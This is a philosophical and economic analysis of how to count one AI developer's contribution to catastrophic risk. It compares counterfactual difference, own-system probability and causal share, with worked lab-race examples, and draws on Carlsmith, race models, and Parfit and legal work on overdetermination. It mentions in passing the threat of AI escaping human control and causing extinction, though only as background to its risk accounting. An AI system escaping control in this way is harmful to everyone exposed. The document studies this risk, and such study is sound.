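# How to count one AI developer's contribution to the risk of catastrophe

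## What does it mean to say that a developer imposes a risk of its own?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. Many researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. In May 2023 the heads of these three companies signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI, as the mathematician Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

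If only one company were developing AI, all the risk would be its own. But several companies are, and they compete and react to one another's plans. So anyone who wants to know how much of the risk is due to Anthropic, for example, must first decide what to count. They could count how much Anthropic's presence changes the total risk, the chance that an Anthropic system sets off the catastrophe, or some share of the risk that all the companies create together. These measures can differ so much that a company adds a good deal of risk by one and reduces it by another.

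### Imposing a risk

The word "risk" has at least five technical meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). The relevant one here is the probability of an unwanted event that may or may not occur. Risk analysts more often multiply that probability by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths, but this doesn't change how companies compare when they could all cause the same catastrophe.

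Imposing a risk means doing something that exposes other people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to, whether or not the harm happens. The philosopher Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, but the man has still seriously wronged him. Smith's everyday example is making toast, which has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour.

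In a footnote, Smith distinguishes the risk that a toast-maker imposes on a neighbour from the risk of dying in a fire that the neighbour faces anyway. The toast-maker imposes only the risk of a death that making the toast causes. The distinction is easy to apply here because nobody changes his breakfast in response to what the neighbours are having. AI companies do change their plans in response to one another, which makes it harder to identify the risk that each one imposes.

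This report is about how to count risk. Häggström's essay is mostly about a separate question, how much risk is acceptable. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. When Häggström wrote, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The driver asks his passengers, but Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's own figure is 2%.

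Häggström cautions that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable again for GPT-6 and for each new model from each rival, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive. (If the risks are independent, thirty-five releases are enough.) Limits of 2% per release, 2% per company and 2% for the whole industry are very different, and choosing the number does not determine which one applies.

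### Why one company's part might matter

The reason to care about one company's part of the risk comes from deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best result. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the total risk is the thing to watch.

Deontologists call such a prohibition a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good and that do not come from a special relationship to someone. For example, most people think a man may not sell his neighbour's rarely used bicycle and give the money to a hospital, even though the hospital would do more good with the money than the neighbour does with the bicycle. In the standard philosophical case, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five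 others, and nearly everyone thinks that would be wrong.

Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute. Others allow a person to override them, especially when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. This exception is awkward for AI because a developer may believe that it is averting a catastrophe by risking one.

Constraints are also agent-relative. An agent-relative rule tells each person not to do a thing themselves, rather than to minimize how much anyone does it. The surgeon may not kill his patient even to stop two other surgeons from killing theirs. More broadly, an agent-relative reason belongs to a particular person and need not be a reason for anybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a parent, who may save her own child even at the cost of not saving two children who are strangers to her. A passer-by has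 no such reason to prefer that child. The parent's case rests on a special relationship, so it is not a constraint in McNaughton and Rawling's sense, but it is agent-relative in the same way.

Many people find this paradoxical, because if such killings are so bad, it seems we should do whatever makes them fewest. Critics add that it is somewhat self-absorbed to avoid doing wrong oneself while the world gets worse. The usual reply is that each of us has a personal duty not to use or kill others, and preventing someone else's wrong does not exempt us from it. A company that builds a dangerous system to forestall a rival's more dangerous one is in much the same position as the surgeon, except that the company risks causing the harm and the surgeon would be certain to cause it.

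Suppose nobody may expose the rest of humanity to more than a certain chance of extinction. Smith discusses a similar rule, on which each person has a right that others not act so that the risk of harm to that person, as a result of the action, exceeds some threshold. Applying such a constraint to a company requires a figure for the risk that company imposes. The total risk can't be that figure because it is the same for every company, so if it exceeded the threshold, a toaster manufacturer would violate the constraint along with the AI developers. The constraint is therefore incomplete without a rule for deciding which part of the total comes "as a result of" what a given company does.

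Someone whose only aim is to lower the total risk doesn't need such a rule. She estimates the risk under each of her options and chooses the one with the lowest total. If that means building a system herself, she builds it. It makes no difference to her whether the danger comes from her own system or someone else's.

Deontologists have long disagreed about when a harm is one's own doing, and their main answers fit AI companies rather badly. The best-known answer is that it depends on what the person intends. On this view, developers are almost entirely excused, because no AI company intends an extinction and good enough consequences can justify merely risking one. Smith has a good example against relying on intention. Someone offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play Russian roulette on a sleeper, using a revolver picked at random from a large stock in which only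 one holds a bullet. The man wants only the toast, but his conduct is hardly better than if he had wanted to endanger the sleeper. A company that wants only revenue or cures is not obviously in a different position.

Another answer depends on whether the developer would cause the catastrophe. Its defenders do not count a person as causing a death if he merely helps someone else cause it, or if he only hastens a death that was about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling man who is dragging him down too. A developer that speeds up a race could try to claim either exemption if a rival's system then causes a disaster. Critics reply that these distinctions do not matter morally, or that nobody can draw them clearly.

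There is also a "control" view, on which a person's agency is involved whenever his choice could have made a difference. The objection is that this includes far too much. If someone throws a rope to two drowning people and so cannot throw it to a third, his choice made a difference to the third, but surely he can justify that by having saved the other two.

### Two companies, three measures

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each building a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and Alder is the more careful. How much risk does Alder impose?

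The first measure is the *counterfactual difference*, which is the total risk with Alder present minus the total risk if Alder had been absent and Birch had been free to react. Birch's reaction can affect the total risk more than anything Alder builds. Without Alder, Birch might slow down because it has nobody to race, or it might hire Alder's engineers and go faster, with less care than they took before. If Birch alone would be more dangerous than the two together, Alder's counterfactual difference is negative, meaning that its presence lowers the total risk.

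One can instead use the *own-system probability*, which is the probability that Alder's system sets off a catastrophe. This is close to Smith's way of counting the toast-maker's risk. The own-system probability can't fall below zero, however reckless Birch would have been alone. But it leaves out any catastrophe that Birch's system sets off because Alder frightened Birch into rushing.

The *causal share* is the part of the two companies' total risk that a stated rule assigns to Alder. The rule might split the risk equally, or in proportion to the computing power each company uses. An equal split gives Alder no credit for its care. Because the share depends on the rule, a figure for a company's share is meaningless unless the rule is also given.

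We can calculate how much these measures could differ, but people already use them side by side, often without noticing when they switch from one to another.

### Carlsmith and Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he worked on the risks of advanced AI. He left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His essay about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is unusually frank about his new employer.

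Carlsmith puts the probability that AI will destroy the future of the human species in double digits. He writes that Anthropic itself has "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this.

That sentence covers two measures. "Causing" most naturally fits the own-system probability, where an Anthropic model is the one that causes the disaster. "Playing an important role" is wider. A company can play an important role in a disaster that a rival's system sets off, for instance by having pushed the rival to hurry, and putting a figure on that role would require something like a causal share. Carlsmith offers neither a figure nor a rule for dividing the risk. He adds that a private company should never have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger. He is stating a constraint here, and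 it does not depend on what other companies would do.

Yet he also thinks that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. One reason is that he feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. This is the counterfactual difference, or something close to it, since he is weighing more than the risk of extinction. He counts things like the alignment research the company shares and the regulation it might support as benefits, and its part in speeding up the race as a harm.

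The two judgements are consistent, because a company can have a serious chance of causing a catastrophe even if humanity's chances would be worse without it. One reader commented under the essay that it reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and was astonished that Carlsmith concludes the opposite. He and the reader may well disagree about the facts too, but part of their disagreement could come from using different measures. Someone who counts by the own-system probability will read the essay as an admission of wrongdoing, while Carlsmith bases his defence of the company on the difference it makes to humanity's chances.

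Carlsmith warns in a footnote that anyone who runs this thought experiment must try to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff might be doing instead. Some might be at non-profits or in government, and others at rival developers, where they could be making the rivals' systems safer or merely helping to finish them sooner. Each guess gives a different baseline, which is the world without Anthropic that one compares with the actual one. He also grants that the concentration of people who worry about AI safety at Anthropic is one of the arguments for thinking the company might do net harm, and a reason why imagining the landscape without it might mislead.

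His third statement is the most quoted kind of defence in this area, though he makes it sound more like a concession. He does not believe that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of any company developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The only viable justifications for trying, he writes, appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. Such a justification works by the counterfactual difference, with a rival in the baseline. It leaves the own-system probability where it was, because a system is no less likely to go wrong for having a competitor waiting behind it. (Whether a waiting competitor should lower the risk that one charges to a company is a dispute in its own right.)

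Carlsmith says there are bad versions of this defence, such as that others will build it anyway and one wants to be part of the action. Häggström is harsher. He lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons the companies press on, but insists that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. He thinks this reasoning, combined with commercial incentives, amounts to anti-social behaviour, like always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so.

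Carlsmith also considers reasons that don't depend on the difference a company makes. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote as an Anthropic employee but speaking only for himself, discusses why a developer might drop out of the race even though it would fall behind. The developer might want to ease the pressure on everyone else to hurry, which is a reason about the total risk. Or it might decide that "you yourself destroying humanity is not acceptable", even if a rival would otherwise bring about the same end. The second reason is agent-relative, and it would apply even if dropping out left the total risk unchanged.

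## What are the three measures, and how far apart can they be?

The three measures are easiest to compare in a race that exactly one lab wins. Assume that the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. Either the system stays under control and its owner keeps anyone else from building a dangerous one, or the system doesn't stay under control and the catastrophe follows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races, makes much the same assumption. This keeps the arithmetic short, but the arithmetic changes if several systems could each destroy the world.

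Each lab i then needs only two numbers. One is qᵢ, the probability that it comes first, and the other is rᵢ, the probability that its system is catastrophic if it does. The q's add up to 100%, and the total risk is

R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Take a careful lab A and two less careful ones, B and C. A has a 40% chance of coming first, and its system would then be catastrophic 10% of the time. B and C each have a 30% chance of coming first and a 30% chance of disaster if they do. The total risk is 4% + 9% + 9% = 22%. (All the numbers for these labs are invented.)

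The own-system probability of lab i is its own term in the sum, qᵢrᵢ. For A that is 40% of 10%, or 4%.

The counterfactual difference is R − R₋ᵢ, where R₋ᵢ is the total risk in the world without lab i. For now, suppose that without A the other two labs would be as careful as before and each would come first half the time. The total risk would then be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 30% = 30%. A's counterfactual difference is 22 − 30 = −8 percentage points, so its presence lowers the total risk.

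The causal share is wᵢR, where the weights wᵢ come from a stated rule and add up to one. An equal split gives A a third of 22%, or 7.3%. If the weights are the labs' chances of coming first, A gets 40% of 22%, or 8.8%. Another rule is the Shapley value, which averages the risk a lab adds over every order in which the labs could have joined.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming first | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
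| Chance of catastrophe if first | 10% | 30% | 30% | |
| Own-system probability | 4% | 9% | 9% | 22% |
| Counterfactual difference (points) | −8 | +3.4 | +3.4 | −1.1 |
| Equal share | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Share by chance of coming first | 8.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 22% |

The figures for B and C assume that if either were missing, the remaining labs would keep their relative chances of winning. Without B, for instance, the odds of A winning rather than C would still be 4 to 3, and the total risk would be 18.6%.

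The own-system probabilities add up to the total risk, and so do the shares under either rule. The counterfactual differences add up to about minus one, so they can't be portions of the 22%. Each difference is a separate calculation for one lab, and they don't have to add up to the total. The share by chance of coming first oddly assigns more risk to A than to B, although A is three times as careful. This happens because A is more likely to win, and the rule ignores what happens after a lab wins.

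It is easy to see why A's counterfactual difference is negative. As long as rivals don't change their behaviour, the total risk is the lab's own term plus the rivals' average risk over the remaining cases:

R = qᵢrᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)R₋ᵢ

Subtracting R₋ᵢ from both sides gives

R − R₋ᵢ = qᵢ(rᵢ − R₋ᵢ)

For A this is 0.4 × (10% − 30%) = −8 points, because A wins 40% of the time and each win replaces a 30% danger with a 10% one. The sign depends only on whether the lab is more or less careful than the labs it displaces. A lab with a 29% chance of disaster would still score slightly below zero against B and C, so a negative score is a low bar for claiming to make the world safer.

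The counterfactual difference equals the own-system probability when nobody would take the missing lab's place. Suppose that in the 40% of cases where A would have won, no one else ever builds such a system. Then the risk without A is the 18% from B and C, and A's difference is +4 points, which is also its own-system probability. If the labs are also identical, an equal share matches the other two measures.

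### When a new lab makes its rivals hurry

So far B and C have ignored A. But a strong new competitor could frighten them into cutting corners. Suppose B and C each have a 30% chance of disaster when they have only each other to beat, and a higher chance r once A enters. Then the total risk with A is

R = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × r = 4% + 0.6r

The risk without A is still 30%, so A's counterfactual difference is 0.6r − 26 percentage points, which is zero when r = 26/0.6 ≈ 43.3%. If A's entry pushes r for B and C above that, A makes the world more dangerous, even though its own system is much safer than theirs. At r = 50%, the total risk is 34% and A's difference is +4 points.

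A's own-system probability stays at 4%, since neither A's chance of winning nor its care has changed. Its shares rise because B and C have become careless, which raises the total. When r is 43.3%, an equal split assigns A 10%, up from 7.3%, and the share by chance of coming first assigns it 12%, up from 8.8%. Both rules would assign A the same increases if B and C had become careless for reasons of their own.

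B and C can also put pressure on A. If they make A hurry, so that its chance of disaster rises from 10% to 20%, A's own-system probability doubles to 8%. The own-system probability therefore depends partly on the rivals, because they affect both A's chance of coming first and how carefully A builds.

In extreme cases the counterfactual difference and the own-system probability can be 100 points apart. If a perfectly safe lab is certain to win, and its rivals would otherwise certainly have killed everyone, its own-system probability is zero and its counterfactual difference is −100 points. If a lab has no chance of winning but its entry panics an otherwise perfectly safe rival into certain disaster, its own-system probability is also zero, but its counterfactual difference is +100 points. No real lab is like either of these, but some companies may slightly resemble the second. A company that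 is far behind and unlikely to build the decisive system can still add a lot to the total risk if the leaders watch it nervously.

### The world without the lab

A's own-system probability depends on A's chance of winning and the chance that its system goes wrong. Both are hard to estimate, but they are facts about the actual race, and people can examine A's systems. Calculating the counterfactual difference also requires estimating the total risk in a world that nobody will ever observe.

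What would B and C look like in that world? A's engineers would be working somewhere, and its investors would have put their money into something. Small changes in these guesses have large effects. Keep the actual world as it was at the start, with a total risk of 22%, and vary only the world without A:

| Without A | Total risk without A | A's counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|
| B and C are as careful as before | 30% | −8 points |
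| B and C hire A's safety staff, and their chance of disaster falls to 20% | 20% | +2 points |
| B and C hire A's other engineers, finish sooner, and their chance of disaster rises to 40% | 40% | −18 points |
| Nobody takes A's place | 18% | +4 points |

A's own-system probability is 4% in every row. The counterfactual difference is positive if the risk without A would be below 22% and negative if it would be above that. Someone who thinks B and C alone would carry a risk between 15% and 40%, which is not an unusually wide range for this subject, can conclude only that A's difference lies between +7 and −18 points.

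Carlsmith thinks Anthropic makes things better on balance, but mentions "the standard sorts of sign-uncertainty that afflict most action in the AI space". He also separates the question of whether the company does good from the question of whether his joining it does. The baseline for the first question is a world without Anthropic, and the baseline for the second is a world where Anthropic carries on without him. The answer to either question could be yes while the answer to the other is no.

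A's effect also depends on when we imagine it disappearing. In the earlier case, A's entry drove B and C from a 30% chance of disaster to 50%. The total risk is 34%, and it would have been 30% if A had never existed, so by that comparison A adds 4 points. But if A closes tomorrow and B and C keep rushing out of habit, the total risk rises to 50%. Compared with that world, A *reduces* the risk by 16 points.

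Both calculations are correct. The first helps someone decide whether to found A, and the second helps someone decide whether to close it. So a company may have made the race more dangerous by entering and still be right that leaving would make it even more dangerous. When a company claims to make the world safer, an outsider should check which baseline it has in mind, because the second doesn't show whether the company should have started.

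There is some evidence that rival labs would be willing to pause if every lab did, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond if a single lab withdrew. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

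### What models of AI races find about adding competitors

Nobody can observe how rivals would behave if a developer didn't exist, so economists and others have tried to derive that behaviour from the rivals' incentives. Most of their models contain identical competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two symmetric players who learn about safety at the same rate, and lists both assumptions among its limitations. With identical labs, the formula qᵢ(rᵢ − R₋ᵢ) gives zero because a newcomer that wins displaces a lab that is just as dangerous, so any change in risk must come from a change in behaviour. These models therefore leave out the difference in risk between labs, which gave A its advantage, and are informative only about how much a new lab makes the others hurry.

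In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than another team winning. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1,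 this is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

By this formula, the third team has a counterfactual difference of +17 points and an own-system probability of 22%, a third of the total. Both measures are positive here and fairly close, but the gap widens as the field grows. The fifth team adds only 5 points, while its own-system probability is still 16%.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful, and only weak ones gamble. With more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak. When capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 6, with enmity at 0.5), the paper's formula gives a disaster probability of 2.1% for two teams and 0.9% for three. The third team lowers the total risk by more than a percentage point, even though it is no more inclined to be careful than the others and its own system has a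 0.3% chance of causing the disaster. If capability matters little, or if all the teams know each other's capability, an extra team raises the risk.

The economist Li Gan presents a more detailed numerical model of a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The earlier a lab finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize.

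In this model, a lab will delay for another month only if doing so lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four. The threshold rises because each lab counts only its own stake in the shared danger, which shrinks as the field grows, and because each additional lab is another rival from whom it can take the prize. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, when the labs put all the computing power the model allows into going faster.

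The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then fitted the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The 53% and the 81% are results, and they are only as reliable as that input. Gan also assumes that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally risky however many labs it contains. He says he isn't estimating how much physical risk a real additional lab would bring. When he instead gives each lab its own fixed amount of danger, labs sometimes slow down as competitors join, but the total risk still rises with each new lab, up to five labs in total, the most he tried.

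To cancel out A's advantage, B and C had to go from a 30% chance of disaster to 43.3%, an increase of 13.3 points, or 44%. A third competitor raises the risk by 17 points (one third) in the first version of the Armstrong model and by 22 points (about 42%) in Gan's. These increases are larger in points but smaller in proportion. The inputs are arbitrary, but reactions of roughly the necessary size seem plausible, so a careful lab can't assume its care is enough to make its presence beneficial.

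Another disagreement is over what happens to a missing lab's resources. In Gan's model every lab brings its own computing power, so if one lab had never existed, its chips wouldn't exist either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed industry-wide pool of resources between speed and safety, so if one firm disappears, the others have its share to spend. The paper still finds that splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk.

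They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Their model gives a more encouraging result for careful entrants. If one company can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. If A's entry influenced B and C in this way, lowering the chance of disaster at each from 30% to 25%, the total risk would be 19%. A's counterfactual difference would then be −11 points, better than the −8 it gets when they ignore it. But the commitment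 has to be credible, and a lab that announces its caution while trying to win may look to B and C like any other competitor.

Gan is less hopeful about the effect of one lab's example. In his three-lab model, when one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two only cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. For small changes, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what each surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times what each surviving lab keeps, which is exactly Gan's baseline.

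Some models do let competitors differ in care. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two countries in a race much like the one between A, B and C. One country wins, and the probability of a safe outcome equals the winner's level of safety, which is 85% for a country that races and 100% for one that observes a moratorium. If a fully safe country still had a one-in-five chance of beating a racing opponent, it would lower the total risk by 3 percentage points (a fifth of 15%) compared with leaving the opponent to race alone, assuming the opponent would race either way.

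Outside the models there is little evidence on how rivals react. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. This suggests that a newcomer does most harm by overtaking others, and that even a careful lab can't become a likely winner without putting pressure on the labs it passes. However, the danger in the game fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas companies share the danger with the whole world and so have less reason to hold back.

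The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for further testing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race as well. If so, a lab that joins the race because the others won't stop is partly responsible for the others continuing.

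A new competitor can lead other firms to hurry or to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe races to the bottom, in which firms release systems too early in order to be first, and find them more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to itself. In that case, an entrant reduces the danger from the firms that wait, partly by taking the early risks itself.

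In the *Racing to Ruin* model, two identical firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and only the leader's technology creates danger. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leader goes at least as far as a monopolist would, so adding the second firm never lowers the risk. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

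A later model by the same two economists makes the world without a given lab still harder to describe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they restrain each other, because each stands to lose everything. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If B and C would be in that middle range without A, even someone who knew everything about their technology and incentives couldn't work out whether they would race, or calculate A's counterfactual difference.

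## How much does each developer add when any one system would be enough?

In the race between A, B and C, only the winner's system mattered, and a careful winner protected everyone from the other two. But a safe system may not protect anyone from other systems. If Alder builds a harmless system and Birch's escapes control a year later, everyone may still die. Each system is then a separate danger, and any one would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

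Parfit (1984) gives a simple version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither made any difference to whether he died.

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Suppose Alder's and Birch's systems are both certain to kill everyone at the same moment. If either system were removed, the other would still kill everyone, so each company's counterfactual difference is zero, even though the total risk is 100%.

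### Parfit's reply, and why he withdrew it

Parfit accepts that X and Y each add zero harm, because on his definition an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off had the agent acted differently. But he argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. X and Y together kill the victim, so each acts wrongly.

He then needs a rule for who belongs to the set, because he would also have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. His rule picks the *smallest* group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which leaves Astaire out. If several labs' systems would each have been enough, the smallest group is all of those labs.

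The rule works less well when a harm needs several parties but not all of them. In one of Parfit's rescue cases, four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred miners, but five stand on it. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so there is no single smallest group. A catastrophe that needed at least three labs to be racing would have the same structure if four were.

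Parfit's reply also gives no figure for one developer's contribution. Parfit assigns the whole harm to the group, and a careful lab belongs to the group as much as a reckless one if its system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. Dividing the harm among companies requires a rule, and Parfit argues in the same chapter against the obvious one, equal shares.

A company might say that it differs from the shooters because the disaster was coming anyway. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which X tricks him into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this, and can save someone else's life by an act that will also kill Parfit at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and that X is "the real murderer", because Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. So Alder can compare itself to Y only if it would have stopped had Birch stopped. If each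 company really would stop as soon as the other did, either could end the danger by stopping first, and each one's counterfactual difference would be the whole risk.

Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took back the appeal to groups, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He distinguished objectively wrong acts, which are wrong given all the relevant facts, from subjectively wrong acts, which are wrong given what the agent has reason to believe. X and Y *together* act wrongly in the objective sense, because together they could have spared their victim. But neither does so individually, just as several people can be strong together though each is weak. Blame falls only on individuals, and it depends on what each intended and had reason to believe.

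So he considers what X and Y might have known. If neither knew about the other, both tried to commit murder and deserve the blame for it. If they agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. If they had not agreed but each was certain that the other would fire, as in a firing squad, whether they are to blame depends on why they fired.

Parfit compares the outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. X and Y are in a flat valley, where neither can climb by moving alone, but together they could reach higher ground. If holding back alone doesn't make things worse, and there is any chance that the others will hold back too, a person ought to do it. But if holding back alone makes things slightly worse, they face a coordination problem, in which each person has to predict what the others will do. Companies that defend staying in the race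 usually claim that holding back alone would make things worse.

Other philosophers also rejected the appeal to groups. *The paradox of group beneficence* (1991), one of the better-known attacks, considers cases where each person's contribution is too small to notice. It concludes that Parfit's view implies either that an outcome can be less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that the agents' intentions separate the wrongful cases from the permissible ones. Like the deontologists' appeal to intention, this view would excuse almost every AI developer.

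*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation* (Petersson, 2004) makes the objection that bears most directly on measurement. It applies Parfit's test for harm to the two shots as a set: the set harms the victim only if he would have been better off had it not occurred. The set would not have occurred if just one shot had been missing, and the other shot would still have killed him. It is arbitrary to assume that both would have been missing. So by Parfit's own test, neither X nor Y harms the victim, and the two shots together needn't either.

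Petersson suggests that if we still want to judge the shots wrong, we can point out that each one starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first. The shot tends toward his death even if something else causes it, just as ice can be tending to break under a skater even if it ends up holding. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can count this tendency against an act that makes no difference. (Petersson doesn't claim that they should, only that people who follow Parfit on the shooters are committed to something like it.) Applied to AI, this would mean counting against a company the chance that its system goes fatally wrong, whether or not another system does so first.

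### Which system is the cause?

In another of Parfit's cases, X again gives him the poison, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect, this time with no good reason. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause produces the harm before a second, which would also have produced it, can act. Parfit thinks that here, too, X and Y harm him only together.

Most people would say that Y killed him and X did not. Petersson agrees that Y alone caused the death, but says that with the simultaneous shots, either both were causes or there is no fact about which one was. Anglo-American courts make a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. If two people's acts would each have been enough and both take effect, courts hold both people liable, but if one act pre-empts the other, they hold only the person whose act did the damage liable.

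Human extinction can happen only once, so unless two systems act at practically the same moment, the first pre-empts the rest, including any that would have escaped a year later. People ordinarily judge that the first system caused the extinction, and the own-system probability follows that judgement.

The usual legal test for causation is the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, neither shooter caused the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on the work of H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, therefore proposed that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together enough to produce the harm, and if the set would not have been enough without it.

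*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) applies the NESS test to a man called Jones, who is shot by one person and poisoned by another, with both taking effect at the same instant. To test the bullet, we leave out the poison. The remaining conditions, such as where the bullet struck and the lack of a surgeon nearby, were enough to kill Jones, but would not have been enough without the bullet, so the bullet was a cause. Leaving out the bullet instead shows that the poison was also a cause. Likewise, two AI systems that destroyed the world simultaneously would both be causes under the test, although neither would have made a difference to the outcome.

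The test has more trouble with pre-emption. In an example from Fumerton and Kress, a ship can't reach port on time because a collapsed bridge blocks the river, and a second bridge further up has collapsed too. Wright says the second collapse was not a cause, since it would delay the ship only if the ship got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the river was blocked further up, the ship was below that blockage and there was no other route. Those facts were enough to keep the ship from its port, so the second collapse passes the test. Wright could require the set to be enough to *cause* the harm, but then he would be defining causation in terms of itself. A dangerous AI system that would have escaped next year is in the same position as the second bridge.

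Fumerton and Kress also object that a sufficient set has to guarantee the harm, but some harms happen by chance. Suppose someone plants a bomb in a house that will go off when a radioactive element decays, which could take one minute or 2,000 years. It destroys the house after five minutes. Nothing guaranteed that, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it obviously caused the destruction. The but-for test gives the right answer here. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, planting the first bomb would pass neither test.

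Under the NESS test, a great many things also count as causes. If a railway worker fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, Bill Gates's failure to watch him is a cause, because the collision also depended on nobody watching the worker. The causes of an AI catastrophe would include the chip makers, the investors and any government that could have stepped in. Fumerton and Kress don't think this defeats the test, because which causes a person must answer for is a separate and partly moral question in law.

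### Two labs whose systems fail independently

X's and Y's shots were each certain to kill, but AI companies don't know whether their own systems or their rivals' will go wrong. This uncertainty usually means each company adds to the total risk, because its system might be the only one to fail.

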